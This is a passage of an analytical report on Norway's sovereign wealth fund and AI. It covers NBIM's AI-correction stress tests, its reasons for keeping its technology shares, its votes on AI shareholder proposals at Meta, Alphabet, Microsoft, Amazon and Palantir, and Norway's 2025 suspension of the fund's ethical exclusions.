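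| Estimated effect of an AI correction | Portfolio at the end of 2024 | Portfolio at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | −29 percent | −53 percent |
| Bonds | +9 percent | +10 percent |
| Property and renewable energy infrastructure | −7 percent | −16 percent |
| Whole fund | −18 percent | −35 percent |
| Total loss | 3,550 billion kroner | 7,439 billion kroner |

NBIM's AI correction scenario is worse than a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, in which the fund would lose about 30 percent of its value. Among the four scenarios for 2025, only a breakup of the world economy into rival blocs caused a larger loss, at 37 percent. The estimates ignore changes in exchange rates. In several past crises the krone weakened, which raised the value of the fund's foreign assets in kroner and reduced its losses.

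The estimated loss nearly doubled in a year because NBIM assumed a larger fall in share prices. It made the scenario more severe because AI spending had grown and the market had become more concentrated in a few companies. The fund's share holdings don't explain the increase. Shares made up about 70 percent of the fund both times, and applying the percentage falls from the 2024 test to the portfolio at the end of 2025 still gives a loss of only 18 percent. NBIM publishes no probability for either version, so the higher estimate doesn't mean that an AI correction had become twice as likely. In August 2026, DW still quoted Javier Capapé, who edits IE University's study of sovereign funds, giving the older estimate of 18 percent.

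None of NBIM's published scenarios involves harm done by AI systems. NBIM selects scenarios by probability as well as severity, and acknowledges that this excludes some catastrophic but very unlikely events. It may count an AI catastrophe among them. But the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave every AI risk they considered a probability above 5 percent, which is hard to describe as very unlikely.

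NBIM could model such harm, because it has already modelled something similar. In its extreme weather scenario, crops fail in two major food-producing regions at the same time, food prices jump, and the fund loses 20 percent. It could model an AI-assisted attack on a payment system in the same way, by estimating how much dividends would fall and how much more return nervous investors would demand.

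The omission could also distort how the fund thinks about regulation. In the 2024 test, regulation was a possible trigger for losses, although NBIM had argued a year earlier that it would benefit from regulation. Both can be true, since a sudden ban might hurt share prices while predictable safety rules helped the economy. But NBIM has estimated only the losses it would face if AI disappointed investors, so its stress tests show a potential cost of restricting AI and no cost of failing to restrict it.

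Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) also has scenarios that it keeps private. In its September 2026 letter to the finance ministry, it describes geopolitical risk scenarios that focus on unlikely events with large consequences. It reviews their probabilities every quarter and rehearses some of them with the ministry. Dangerous uses of AI might well be included in these scenarios, so their absence from the published tests doesn't prove that NBIM has never considered them.

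### Why does NBIM keep the shares?

NBIM was warning about AI shares by October 2024, when Tangen said the boom was creating a risk that investors had never seen before (Hogg, 2024, *AI stock boom has created a ‘risk we’ve never seen before’*). After the first stress test, NBIM had no plans to change how much it invested in American or Chinese technology, according to AsianInvestor's *World’s largest SWF maintains tech stance despite DeepSeek AI shock*.

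The reason is in the letter of September 2026, written after the finance ministry asked for NBIM's assessment of the growing concentration in the fund's benchmark index. In it, the central bank's governor, Ida Wolden Bache, and Tangen acknowledge that many of the largest companies now depend on returns on AI infrastructure, American technology regulation and access to advanced chips. A shock to any of these could affect much of the index. In August, Tangen had told the news agency NTB more bluntly that a single thing could now "torpedo" a lot of the fund, whereas each company used to have its own problems (the interview ran in Digi.no's *Tangen*).

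One remedy would be to cap the weight of any company or sector in the benchmark. The bank advises against this, partly because a cap could make the fund miss the gains of the most successful companies. Its figures give this objection little support. In a simulation from 1994 to 2026, an index without a cap returned 8.80 percent a year, compared with 8.71 percent when each company was limited to 1 percent of the index and 8.82 percent when the limit was 3 percent. Volatility hardly differed either, so caps would have made little difference to return or risk.

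The bank's better argument is that a cap would miss much of the AI risk. Investors' hopes for AI also raise share prices outside the technology sector, so a limit on that sector would cover only part of the exposure. If a giant company split in two, each half might fit under the cap while the fund's exposure stayed the same. Past returns don't clearly support selling either. The American stock market was highly concentrated in the late 1960s and around 2000, and about a decade of weak returns followed each peak. But over the past 50 years, returns in the decade after periods of high concentration averaged 7.4 percent a year above the risk-free rate, only slightly lower than the 7.6 percent after periods of low concentration.

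The bank concludes that this risk "must be accepted as a feature of a market-weighted index." It sees more promise in gradually diversifying the fund into unlisted assets. If AI shares crashed, the fund's rules would normally lead it to buy more shares, because it aims to keep about 70 percent of its money in them. The fund is also too large to sell its holdings quickly in a crisis.

The politicians responsible for the fund seem equally committed to this. Nag and Gjerde (2026), in *Frykter ikke boblesprekk*, report that the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, wanted the fund to stay invested through rises and falls. According to Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026), the fund soon lost about 8 percent of its value, or more than $160 billion, in a little over four months ending in early November 2026, mainly because of American companies.

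Staying invested makes sense for a fund that can wait decades for prices to recover, but waiting doesn't help against irreversible harm. An owner that has decided not to sell also has more reason than most to influence the companies it keeps. The ministry's questions were about the index, and the letter doesn't discuss what NBIM might do as a shareholder to make AI safer. The letter does say that it has become more important for others to see the fund as a financial investor. That concern could discourage NBIM from confronting an American AI developer about public safety, unless it can explain doing so in terms of the fund's returns.

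Tangen gave his starkest warning in *The Finance Speech* (Tangen, 2026), at a political festival in Arendal, Norway, on 11 August 2026. He asked whether the fund could disappear. He imagined the AI bubble bursting just as a trade war between the United States and China escalated, leading companies and households to cut spending and pay off debt all at once. Something similar happened in the Great Depression. He said that central banks now have better tools, but that nobody can rule out a repeat.

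In that case, Tangen assumed, the fund's shares would lose at least 80 percent of their value. Since shares make up about 70 percent of a fund worth 22,000 billion kroner, the loss would exceed 12,000 billion and leave less than 10,000 billion. Norway's fiscal rule allows the government to spend about 3 percent of the fund each year, so annual spending from the fund would have to fall from 579 billion kroner to about 290 billion. That cut equals the defence budget plus the cost of running every hospital in the country.

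The warning came even though the fund returned 9.4 percent in the first half of the year, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF* (2026). Tangen wanted Norwegians to prepare mentally for a large loss while times were good, so that they wouldn't panic and make bad decisions.

He also said that a nuclear war or biological terrorism would make the fund worthless and that Norwegians would then have "entirely different concerns," before moving on to scenarios he considered more likely. Setting such events aside is reasonable in a speech about the national budget, because no investment strategy could protect the fund from them. But he did not discuss what an owner could do to make them less likely. AI may make biological terrorism easier, and the GPFG owns shares in several of the companies whose safeguards are supposed to prevent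 that.

### Limits that NBIM sets itself

NBIM describes itself as a minority investor that can't direct companies to take action, which is accurate because it owns a little over 1 percent of most of the large AI companies. It also chooses not to interfere in how a company operates. Ihenacho writes that NBIM doesn't "micromanage" companies and wants to be a supportive investor that challenges the board when needed. NBIM might see asking a company to delay a particular model as micromanagement, even if it didn't see asking for an independent safety audit that way.

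The rules that restrict NBIM's climate work also apply to AI. They bar it from approaching foreign politicians, coordinating votes and joining coalitions aimed mainly at policymakers. NBIM also hires no lobbyists, makes no political contributions and won't agree with other investors on what to buy. These limits make it easier for NBIM to present the fund as a purely financial investor.

NBIM has still worked with other investors within these limits. It spent three years working with other asset managers on the pay of American chief executives, arguing for simple share awards that executives must hold for a long time. In 2025, Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, began treating such awards more favourably in its American policy. NBIM also jointly led talks with a mining company in 2024 as part of a group of investors concerned with human rights.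 Its published rules would not prevent it from joining similar talks with an AI developer, provided that the investors made no agreement on how to vote.

One of NBIM's three AI priorities from 2023 has led to a joint project with UNICEF. In 2025 they launched guidance for companies on how to report their effects on children's rights online. UNICEF had reviewed 195 corporate reports and found meaningful information on the subject in only 27 percent. NBIM could support similar guidance for AI developers, covering which dangerous capabilities they test for, who checks the results, and what serious incidents have occurred.

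NBIM could also do more to support the regulation it expects to benefit from. It answers public consultations, including some on proposed European laws. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, NBIM responded to 27 consultations, including ones on multiple-vote shares and on firms that rate companies' sustainability, but none had AI in its title. AI also doesn't appear in its descriptions of the 30 consultations it answered in 2024 or the 34 it answered in 2025. NBIM may have raised the subject in the OECD's expert group or in meetings with regulators, but there is little public evidence that it has supported any particular AI rule.

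NBIM pays for research into risks that matter to the whole portfolio, such as possible tipping points in the loss of species and habitats. Its 2024 and 2025 reports list no project on AI risk, but one project that ended in 2024 bears on universal ownership. In laboratory experiments led by Martin Schmalz of the University of Oxford, corporate managers considered their shareholders' potential profits from competing companies. If managers behave this way outside the laboratory, an AI company might give some weight to its owners' other investments even if they don't formally ask it to. The experiments concerned competitors' profits, though, and managers may find it harder to consider a small chance of disaster spread across thousands of companies.

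Despite its limits, NBIM can also influence companies through its public voting record. Research by two Swiss academics and an NBIM employee found that when NBIM announced in advance that it would vote against a proposal, total opposition rose by about 3 percentage points on average. At a company where NBIM owns little more than 1 percent, its announcement could therefore sway more votes than NBIM itself casts.

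## How have state-backed funds voted on AI at shareholder meetings?

NBIM's talks with companies are mostly private, but its votes are public. It supported five of 19 proposals about AI at five American technology companies in 2025 and 2026. Shareholders did not use any of the 19 to ask how a company tests its most capable models or would prevent a catastrophe. The votes therefore show how NBIM treats requests about AI in general, but not whether it would support one about systemic AI risk.

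### How a proposal reaches the ballot

A shareholder needs only a small stake to put a proposal to a vote at an American company. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting* (2025) gives the thresholds as $2,000 of shares held for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. In Britain, a filer needs 5 percent of the votes or 100 shareholders. Low thresholds are a major reason why 65 percent of the environmental and social proposals at the fund's companies since 2020 were American. Religious orders, small ethical investment firms and conservative campaign groups file many of them.

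The company prints the shareholder proposal in the documents it sends shareholders before the annual meeting, along with the board's recommendation, which is usually to vote against it. The result is usually advisory.

NBIM considers whether the issue a proposal raises is material to the company, whether the request is too prescriptive, and what the company has already done about the issue. The fund's portfolio managers took part in voting decisions at 533 companies in the first half of 2025. Those companies made up 55 percent of the value of the fund's shareholdings, so the managers probably had a say at some of the large AI companies. NBIM publishes its voting decisions before the meeting, with a short reason if it opposes the board.

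NBIM supported 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 in 2024. Part of the drop occurred because shareholders voted on fewer such proposals, 316 instead of 472. But IPE reports that NBIM also supported a smaller share of them, 23 percent instead of 34 percent. At the 2024 rate, it would have supported about 107 in 2025. The fall in the number of proposals therefore accounts for roughly 53 of the 87 fewer votes in favor, and NBIM's lower rate of support accounts for the other 34.

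Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) attributes its lower support to a decline in the quality of the proposals, many of which it considered misdirected or immaterial. It mainly rejects proposals because they are too prescriptive or because the company already meets its expectations. Outsiders can't easily check this judgment about quality, but other investors' support also fell, and NBIM found it historically low across the market in the first half of 2025.

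### What did the AI proposals ask for?

The table below groups the proposals by the risk they address. NBIM's votes come from its own records. Meta's results come from its regulatory filing, reproduced in Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc — Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) reports Alphabet's results from the equivalent filing, and GeekWire reported Microsoft's from its filing. Amazon's results come from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Palantir's come from *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*, on the website of PRI, an investor network. The last column estimates support after removing the votes of controlling founders or other insiders.

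| Risk | Meeting | Request | NBIM's vote | Support (percent) | Without insiders (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Meta, May 2026 | Assess the privacy effects of using chatbot conversations for advertising | For | 6.6 | 21.3 |
| Data | Meta, May 2026 | Report on improper use of outside data in AI | Against | 10.2 | 32.9 |
| Data | Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on improper use of outside data in AI | Against | 12.2 | 37.6 |
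| Data | Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on oversight of data used in AI | Against | over 13 | – |
| Data | Amazon, 2025 | Report on unethical use of outside data in AI | Against | lost | – |
| Human rights | Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on customer data, including governments' use of cloud and AI | For | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Human rights | Palantir, June 2026 | Assess how its products affect human rights | For | 12.5 | 56 (a filer's figure) |
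| Human rights | Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records | For | over 27 | – |
| Human rights | Microsoft, December 2025 | Assess whether its checks stop customers misusing AI and cloud services | Against | over 26 | – |
| Human rights | Amazon, 2025 | Independent review of how the board oversees AI's human rights risks | Against | lost | – |
| Misinformation and speech | Alphabet, June 2026 | Independent report on AI-generated misinformation | For | 9.3 | 28.6 |
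| Misinformation and speech | Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on censorship by generative AI | Against | under 1 | – |
| Environment | Meta, May 2026 | Explain how it will meet climate goals as data centres grow | Against | 6.9 | 22.3 |
| Environment | Alphabet, June 2026 | Explain how it will meet climate goals as data centres grow | Against | 7.3 | 22.6 |
| Environment | Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on water use and AI | Against | 1.5 | 4.6 |
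| Environment | Amazon, 2026 | Report on data centres and climate goals | Against | 18.4 | – |
| Environment | Amazon, 2025 | Report on data centres and climate goals | Against | 20.1 | – |
| Environment | Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | Against | 8.8 | – |
| Board oversight | Alphabet, June 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI risk | Against | 3.7 | 11.5 |

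Some of these requests relate to harm to whole societies. Misinformation can affect an election, and a government with AI tools can watch or target millions of people. A board committee responsible for AI would presumably also hear about a model that could help someone make a weapon. But no proposal asked directly about such a model, and none asked for capability thresholds, independent safety tests before release, or a plan for what to do if a company lost control of a system.

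Other AI proposals on the 2025 ballots addressed similar subjects. Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal about discrimination by generative AI, according to Glass Lewis. They also voted on one about AI-driven advertising, which Schelde presented for a Danish pension fund and its co-filers (*Alphabet 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders Statement on Proposal Number 12*, 2025). Meta's ballot included a proposal on deepfakes, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy Filing summary*. Apple's 2026 ballot had no AI proposal, and its only shareholder proposal concerned the company's ties to China (Boardroom Alpha, *Apple Inc*, 2026).

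Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had no public shareholders for most of this period, so nobody could file a proposal with them in this way. That doesn't explain the lack of safety proposals at Alphabet and Meta, which also develop advanced models. Gordon advised index funds to support campaigns that specialists start, but a fund that follows this advice has nothing to support until a specialist files a proposal. NBIM has filed climate proposals itself and could have done the same on AI safety.

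### How did NBIM choose?

NBIM gave the same reason for all 14 refusals: the company did not appear to have significant gaps in how it managed or reported the risk. For the five proposals it supported, it used a standard statement about companies whose disclosure does not meet NBIM's needs as a financial investor. These reasons show which test NBIM applied, but not which facts persuaded it. NBIM has published longer explanations of selected votes since 2024, but its records for these meetings contain only the standard wording.

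At Meta, Norges Bank Investment Management supported five of the ten shareholder proposals. They called for the chatbot assessment, equal voting rights, voting results broken down by type of share, a report on human rights checks, and a report on antisemitism and hate. It opposed a proposal for an annual vote on executive pay, which received 27 percent of the vote, the most of any shareholder proposal that day.

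The chatbot proposal covered only data privacy. According to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc* (2026), the filers wanted Meta to describe how it collects what people type and say to its chatbots, how it uses this to personalise advertising and content, and how users can opt out. Meta replied that its privacy teams and existing disclosures made the assessment redundant. The privacy harm is real, but protecting users' conversations would not prevent a company from releasing a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

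Alphabet's Proposal 11 came closer to addressing large-scale harm. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) describes a coalition of more than 40 investors that wanted to know whether Google can see how governments use its cloud and AI tools, and whether it would intervene if it found abuse. The requested report would cover surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting. The proposal cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, and two Jewish organisations opposed the proposal, saying it singled out Israel. Norges Bank Investment Management voted in favour, but it lists the item as a report on customer data privacy risks, so its vote may reflect a wish for better privacy disclosure more than a view on military AI.

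Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) has voted consistently on some AI subjects. According to its voting record, it supported proposals for reports on AI misinformation at Microsoft in 2024 and Alphabet in 2026. It also opposed all four proposals about the data used to build AI, at Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative campaign group, filed the ones at Meta and Alphabet, where they won more support from outside shareholders than any other AI proposal. Glass Lewis had recommended voting for a similar proposal at Alphabet in 2025. NBIM was therefore less willing to support these proposals than many other investors.

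In its 2023 view on AI, Norges Bank Investment Management held boards accountable for AI and asked for independent verification. Two of its votes are difficult to reconcile with that view. It opposed an independent assessment of how Amazon's board oversees the human rights risks of AI, and a year later it opposed adding AI to the duties of Alphabet's audit committee. The Alphabet vote is easier to defend because the company had set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, so a shareholder could reasonably think that oversight by a second committee would add little. However, the new committee met only once in 2025.

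The human rights votes are also hard to reconcile. At Microsoft, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) supported the report on risky countries but opposed an assessment of whether the company's checks prevent customers from misusing its AI and cloud products. Six months later, NBIM supported two proposals at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and immigration authorities, for a human rights assessment and an independent report on its checks. NBIM may have found Microsoft's existing disclosure better than Palantir's, but the reason for the difference isn't clear from its standard wording.

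Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) has not used its strongest vote, a vote against a director, over AI at any of these meetings. In 2025, it opposed at least one director at each of 35 companies because of sustainability risks, which were environmental at 28 companies and social at seven. But it supported every director at Alphabet and Palantir in 2026 and, according to its latest Amazon voting record, every director at Amazon in both years. At Meta, it withheld support from one director, John Elkann, because it doubted that he had enough time for the job. At Microsoft, it opposed Satya Nadella because he is both chair and chief executive.

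### What did public pension funds do?

Public pension funds have also put pressure on some of these companies, often by means other than voting. The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3tn fund backs a human-rights review at Palantir* reports that New York City's comptroller, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, asked Palantir for an independent human rights assessment in February 2026, and that the Dutch pension fund ABP sold its Palantir shares. ABP can therefore no longer vote at the company, while NBIM kept its shares and voted for both human rights proposals.

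At Meta, the Illinois state treasurer co-filed the request that the company publish voting results by type of share. Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, argued for this before the meeting in its *PRE-declaration* (2026). Elo, a Finnish pension insurer, voted against six of Alphabet's directors in 2025, including the co-founder Larry Page. Such votes can make a board more accountable for everything it does, including AI, but they do not show what these funds think of any particular AI risk.

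### Why couldn't the proposals win at Meta and Alphabet?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, owns shares that carry ten votes each, which gave him about 3.42 billion votes at the 2026 meeting. Shareholders cast about 4.97 billion votes on the chatbot proposal, including abstentions. Zuckerberg had 69 percent of them, so the proposal would have failed even if every other shareholder had voted yes. NBIM owns 1.2 percent of Meta's shares but has only 0.5 percent of the votes, according to The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment* (2026).

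Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class C shares carry none, and its Class B shares, which insiders hold, carry ten. Class B shares make up 6.9 percent of all shares but have 58.9 percent of the votes. Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52.7 percent of the votes.

Neither company publishes results by type of share, so analysts estimate how the other shareholders voted. They assume that the founders voted all their shares as the board recommended, and subtract those votes from the total against. *Meta AGM Results*, by Mr. CorpGov, does this for Zuckerberg's votes on the chatbot proposal, which received 328 million votes in favour and 4,629 million against. Removing Zuckerberg's 3,419 million votes leaves 1,210 million against and raises support from 6.6 to 21.3 percent.

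The effect is largest for the proposals to give every share one vote. Support rises from 26.5 to 85 percent at Meta. At Alphabet, it rises from 31 to 96 percent if all Class B votes are removed, so the founders blocked a change that nearly all other voters wanted.

On AI, though, the other shareholders mostly agreed with the founders. The founders' extra votes guaranteed that AI proposals would fail, but the proposals would also have failed with one vote per share, since none at either company won more than 38 percent without the extra votes. AI proposals also lost at Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder has a voting majority.

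Palantir may be an exception. Susan Francois, whose religious order co-filed the human rights proposal there, claims that 56 percent of investors who weren't insiders voted for it. Her claim appears in a campaign document, Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), and the people behind it have an interest in a high figure. If the figure is right, NBIM voted with most outside investors, and insiders outvoted them.

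Support for AI proposals has also been falling. According to Glass Lewis, AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta received an average of 21.4 percent in 2024, 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. Some of the latest drop comes from the mix of proposals. The 2026 average seems to include a request for a worker-oriented AI council at Amazon, which won 0.001 percent, and Amazon had fewer of the data and human rights proposals that tend to do better. Even so, shareholders do not appear to be becoming more eager to instruct boards about AI.

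### Does a losing vote change anything?

NBIM argues that support for a proposal can prompt a board to act even when the vote isn't binding, especially if support is high. This is plausible where directors worry about re-election, but less so at a company whose founder can re-elect them alone. At Alphabet, a proposal to give every share an equal vote won more than 30 percent of the vote in both 2025 and 2026, including nearly all outside shareholders' votes in 2026, but the founders have kept their extra votes.

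There is little evidence that shareholder pressure has influenced how companies handle AI. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the audit committee proposal influenced Alphabet before the vote, because the company set up a new risk committee and then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal. But Alphabet set up the committee about eight months before the meeting and may have had other reasons. Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its services in September 2025, three months before its shareholders voted on misuse. It acted after finding evidence that supported a report in the Guardian, so the decision owed more to the Guardian's reporting than to the vote.

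The 26 percent vote at Microsoft helped the campaign grow. The shareholders who filed the proposal in 2025 held $80 million of Microsoft shares, while those who filed it again for the meeting on 8 December 2026 held more than $300 million. But the second filing suggests that Microsoft had not published the assessment they wanted.

The size of a losing vote can also determine whether a proposal may return. Under US rules, a company can generally exclude a proposal from later ballots if it won less than 5 percent in its first vote. Alphabet's audit committee proposal fell below that threshold, while Meta's chatbot proposal was above it. NBIM had about 33 million Meta shares, so it may have supplied up to a tenth of the votes for the chatbot proposal. The number may have been lower, because NBIM lends out some shares and cannot vote on those. A fund with half a percent of the votes can therefore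 help a proposal qualify to return, even when the proposal has no chance of passing.

NBIM's early announcements might add to this effect. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin Asset Management, which led the Alphabet campaign, told Nolan that NBIM's support showed the concern went beyond "Zevin and a handful of investors." The research mentioned earlier found that NBIM's announcements raised opposition by about 3 percentage points on proposals the fund opposed, but its announcements may affect support for a shareholder's request differently.

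At Meta and Alphabet, the AI proposals that NBIM supported did only slightly better than those it opposed, which suggests that other investors did not follow it closely on AI. Excluding the founders' votes, the three proposals it supported won an average of 23 percent, and the six it opposed won 22 percent. This comparison is crude because the requests differed, and the three might have done worse without NBIM's support.

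Microsoft's two human rights proposals allow a closer comparison, since shareholders voted on them at the same meeting. The proposal NBIM supported won just over 27 percent of the vote, and the one it opposed won just over 26 percent. NBIM's stake was about 1.35 percent, according to Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway*, so its shares could account for most or all of the gap. But Institutional Shareholder Services, a rival of Glass Lewis, had recommended voting for the proposal NBIM opposed, which probably offset some of NBIM's influence.

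Each NBIM voting record carries a notice that it "is not intended to influence the vote of other shareholders," but NBIM publishes the records early enough for other investors to react. LPPI, which manages British public pension money, publishes its votes in quarterly reports such as the *2026 Q2 Shareholder Voting Report* (2026), too late for other investors to follow them.

### Why might there be fewer AI votes in future?

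For decades, American companies that wanted to leave a shareholder's proposal off the ballot usually asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, whether they would object. Rule 14a-8 lists the permitted grounds, such as that a proposal would micromanage the company. In November 2025, the staff announced that they would stop reviewing these requests for the season. Companies could then exclude a proposal on their own judgment, at the risk of a lawsuit from the shareholder who filed it.

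In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals from its ballot. SEC staff agreed to exclude five, the filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. At the 2025 rate, two or three would have. Apple also argued that a proposal would micromanage it, according to Minerva Analytics, and the only proposal left on its ballot was the one about China. Alphabet and Meta, which had little to fear from a vote, made little use of their new freedom to exclude proposals. In 2026, Alphabet tried to exclude only one and Meta none.

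The SEC went further in 2026 and proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 altogether (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). Shareholders would then have to rely on state law and on each company's willingness to print their requests. The NLPC had already asked several companies to promise continued access. In September, Microsoft settled with the NLPC without a shareholder vote, agreeing to preserve shareholders' rights to file proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). A filer can therefore sometimes win a concession by threatening a vote, at least when the company gives up little.

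Large funds would lose less than small filers if the rule disappeared, because NBIM can get a meeting with a board, which a religious order often can't. But NBIM's public record on AI consists almost entirely of votes on other shareholders' proposals. If companies stop putting those proposals on the ballot, NBIM's main remaining public vote would be on directors, and it has not yet opposed a director over AI at any of these five companies.

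## Did Norway put its technology shares ahead of its ethics rules?

Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions from the GPFG in November 2025, after the finance minister warned that the rules could lead the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Norway therefore put those shares first, at least while the suspension lasts. The dispute was about the companies' work for Israel, not systemic AI risk. But it tested whether the fund could use exclusion, its strongest sanction, against the largest companies that build AI.

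### How the exclusion system worked

The system dated from 2004. The finance ministry set the criteria with parliament's backing, and an independent Council on Ethics looked for companies that breached them. The Council could recommend that the central bank, Norges Bank, exclude such a company or place it under observation. The bank's executive board made the decision.

Some criteria concerned products. The bank had to exclude companies that made tobacco, recreational cannabis or certain weapons, and in practice it also had to exclude many coal companies. Other criteria concerned conduct, such as serious human rights violations, severe environmental damage and gross corruption. The bank could exclude a company if there was an unacceptable risk that it contributed to such conduct, but it didn't have to, and it was supposed to consider first whether engagement would work better.

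The Council's assessments rarely led to exclusion. It assessed more than 1,000 cases from 2015 to 2025, and the bank excluded 88 companies on its advice, according to the Council on Ethics' *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*. In seven cases the bank only observed a company that the Council wanted excluded, and it chose to engage with ten other companies instead of following the Council's advice to exclude or observe them. By November 2025, 180 companies were on the exclusion list, many of them coal companies that the bank had excluded without involving the Council.

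The Council made its ethical assessments independently of financial and political considerations, so a company's size did not protect it. It also published its reasoning once the fund had sold the shares. Fouche, reporting for Reuters in May 2026, quotes an environmental campaigner saying that even Danish pension funds rely on these documents. An exclusion could therefore affect far more money than the GPFG's own.

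### From bulldozers to cloud computing

The war in Gaza put the system under strain. In August 2025, during an election campaign, the newspaper Aftenposten revealed that the fund had invested in a company that maintained bombers used there. Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left Party, said her party would not negotiate a budget with Labour until the fund had divested from a number of companies. On 25 August, the fund announced that it had divested from five Israeli companies and Caterpillar, the American manufacturer whose bulldozers had demolished houses in Gaza (Wergeland and Lydersen, *Kraftige reaksjoner på oljefond-råd*, 2026). The US State Department said it was "very concerned" about the decision on Caterpillar.

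The reasoning applied to Caterpillar, whose machines the Israeli military had used, could also apply to a company that sells computing services to the Israeli government. Francesca Albanese, a UN special rapporteur, had already reported that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon gave almost the whole Israeli government access to their cloud and AI technology.

The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, himself linked the ethics rules to the technology shares. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025) reports him saying that the Council had planned to look into technology companies such as these three soon. An independent body might then decide to withdraw from some of the world's largest companies, which he said would "undermine the purpose of the fund to be a broad, diversified global investment fund." Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion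 Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reports that he said a few days later that the Caterpillar case had risked setting a "template".

Labour members tabled the proposal on 4 November 2025, and parliament passed it the same day without the usual committee stage or a hearing, according to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by ICAN Norge, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) reports that the vote was 85 to 17. Labour won with the support of the Conservatives, the Progress Party and two smaller parties, against the left-wing parties it normally relies on. Arild Hermstad, the leader of the Greens, said that a big enough company could now do whatever it wanted.

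On 7 November the finance ministry issued temporary rules, and the government appointed a committee to review the whole framework. The Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) keep the old criteria, but the Council now passes its findings on companies that breach them to Norges Bank, which may talk to the company, use its votes, or sell the shares if its ordinary investment mandate allows. Neither body can start a new exclusion, and the Council's risk assessments stay secret. Fouche found that by May 2026 the fund had made no ethical divestments since the suspension.

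This leaves voting as the fund's main public response to a controversial company. Amnesty and several Norwegian parties had criticised the fund for owning Palantir, and in June 2026 it voted for all three shareholder proposals at the company. ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review at software developing firm* (2026) attributes the vote to public pressure. The fund had 0.89 percent of the votes and Palantir's founders control the board, so the fund could do little more than express disapproval.

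### Was the motive returns or Washington?

Stoltenberg's stated reason was financial. The GPFG pays for about a quarter of Norway's public spending, and he argued that it would stop being a broad index fund if it had to sell its shares in the technology giants. He repeated this reason in a May 2026 interview, in which Fouche mentions Nvidia, Meta and Amazon as companies whose shares the fund might have had to sell.

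The holdings at risk of exclusion were worth as much as $230 billion, or about 11 percent of the fund, which is roughly what it had invested in the seven largest American technology companies together. Its holdings in the three companies Stoltenberg named were worth just under $120 billion in June 2026, so the higher figure applies only if exclusions would have spread well beyond them. The fund would not have lost this money, since it would have sold the shares at market prices and bought others. But its portfolio would have been less diversified, and it would have missed any later gains in the shares it sold. Limits on large companies hardly changed the return in the central bank's simulation, though excluding several of the largest completely would be a more drastic step.

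The claim that the rules could force a sale was also exaggerated, because Norges Bank's board made the final decision and could have chosen to engage with the company instead. But the board usually followed the Council's advice, and it could not have justified rejecting a published recommendation by saying the company was too large to exclude. Stoltenberg therefore had reason to be concerned. IPE reports that leading Norwegian academics supported the suspension because large, "arbitrary" exclusions threatened the fund's practice of staying close to the index.

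There is good evidence of a second motive. When Stoltenberg explained the suspension, he mentioned that the United States had publicly raised concerns about Caterpillar. The committee's mandate, set out in the Norwegian government's *Vedlegg II til kongelig resolusjon 7. november 2025* (2025), includes considering whether the ethics rules should take account of Norway's wider economic, foreign policy and security interests. *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), a government white paper to parliament, warns that others may see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy and react against it. The central bank's governor, Ida Wolden Bache, said some aspects of how the bank manages the fund might build confidence in it at home "while weakening its position and investment opportunities abroad" (Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at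 home and abroad*).

Bergstø accused the government of giving in to Donald Trump's "fearmongering". The government strenuously denies that it acted because it feared upsetting him.

The scope of the suspension doesn't show whether Norway was worried about diversification or about Washington. The government could have exempted only the largest companies from exclusion if its sole concern was diversification, or only American companies if it was Washington. Instead it stopped new exclusions of companies of every size and nationality, perhaps because either exemption would have been embarrassing to put in writing. The timing is more informative, because the suspension came about two months after the American reaction to the fund's sale of Caterpillar. Caterpillar was one of thousands of companies in the fund, and selling it had no noticeable effect on diversification.

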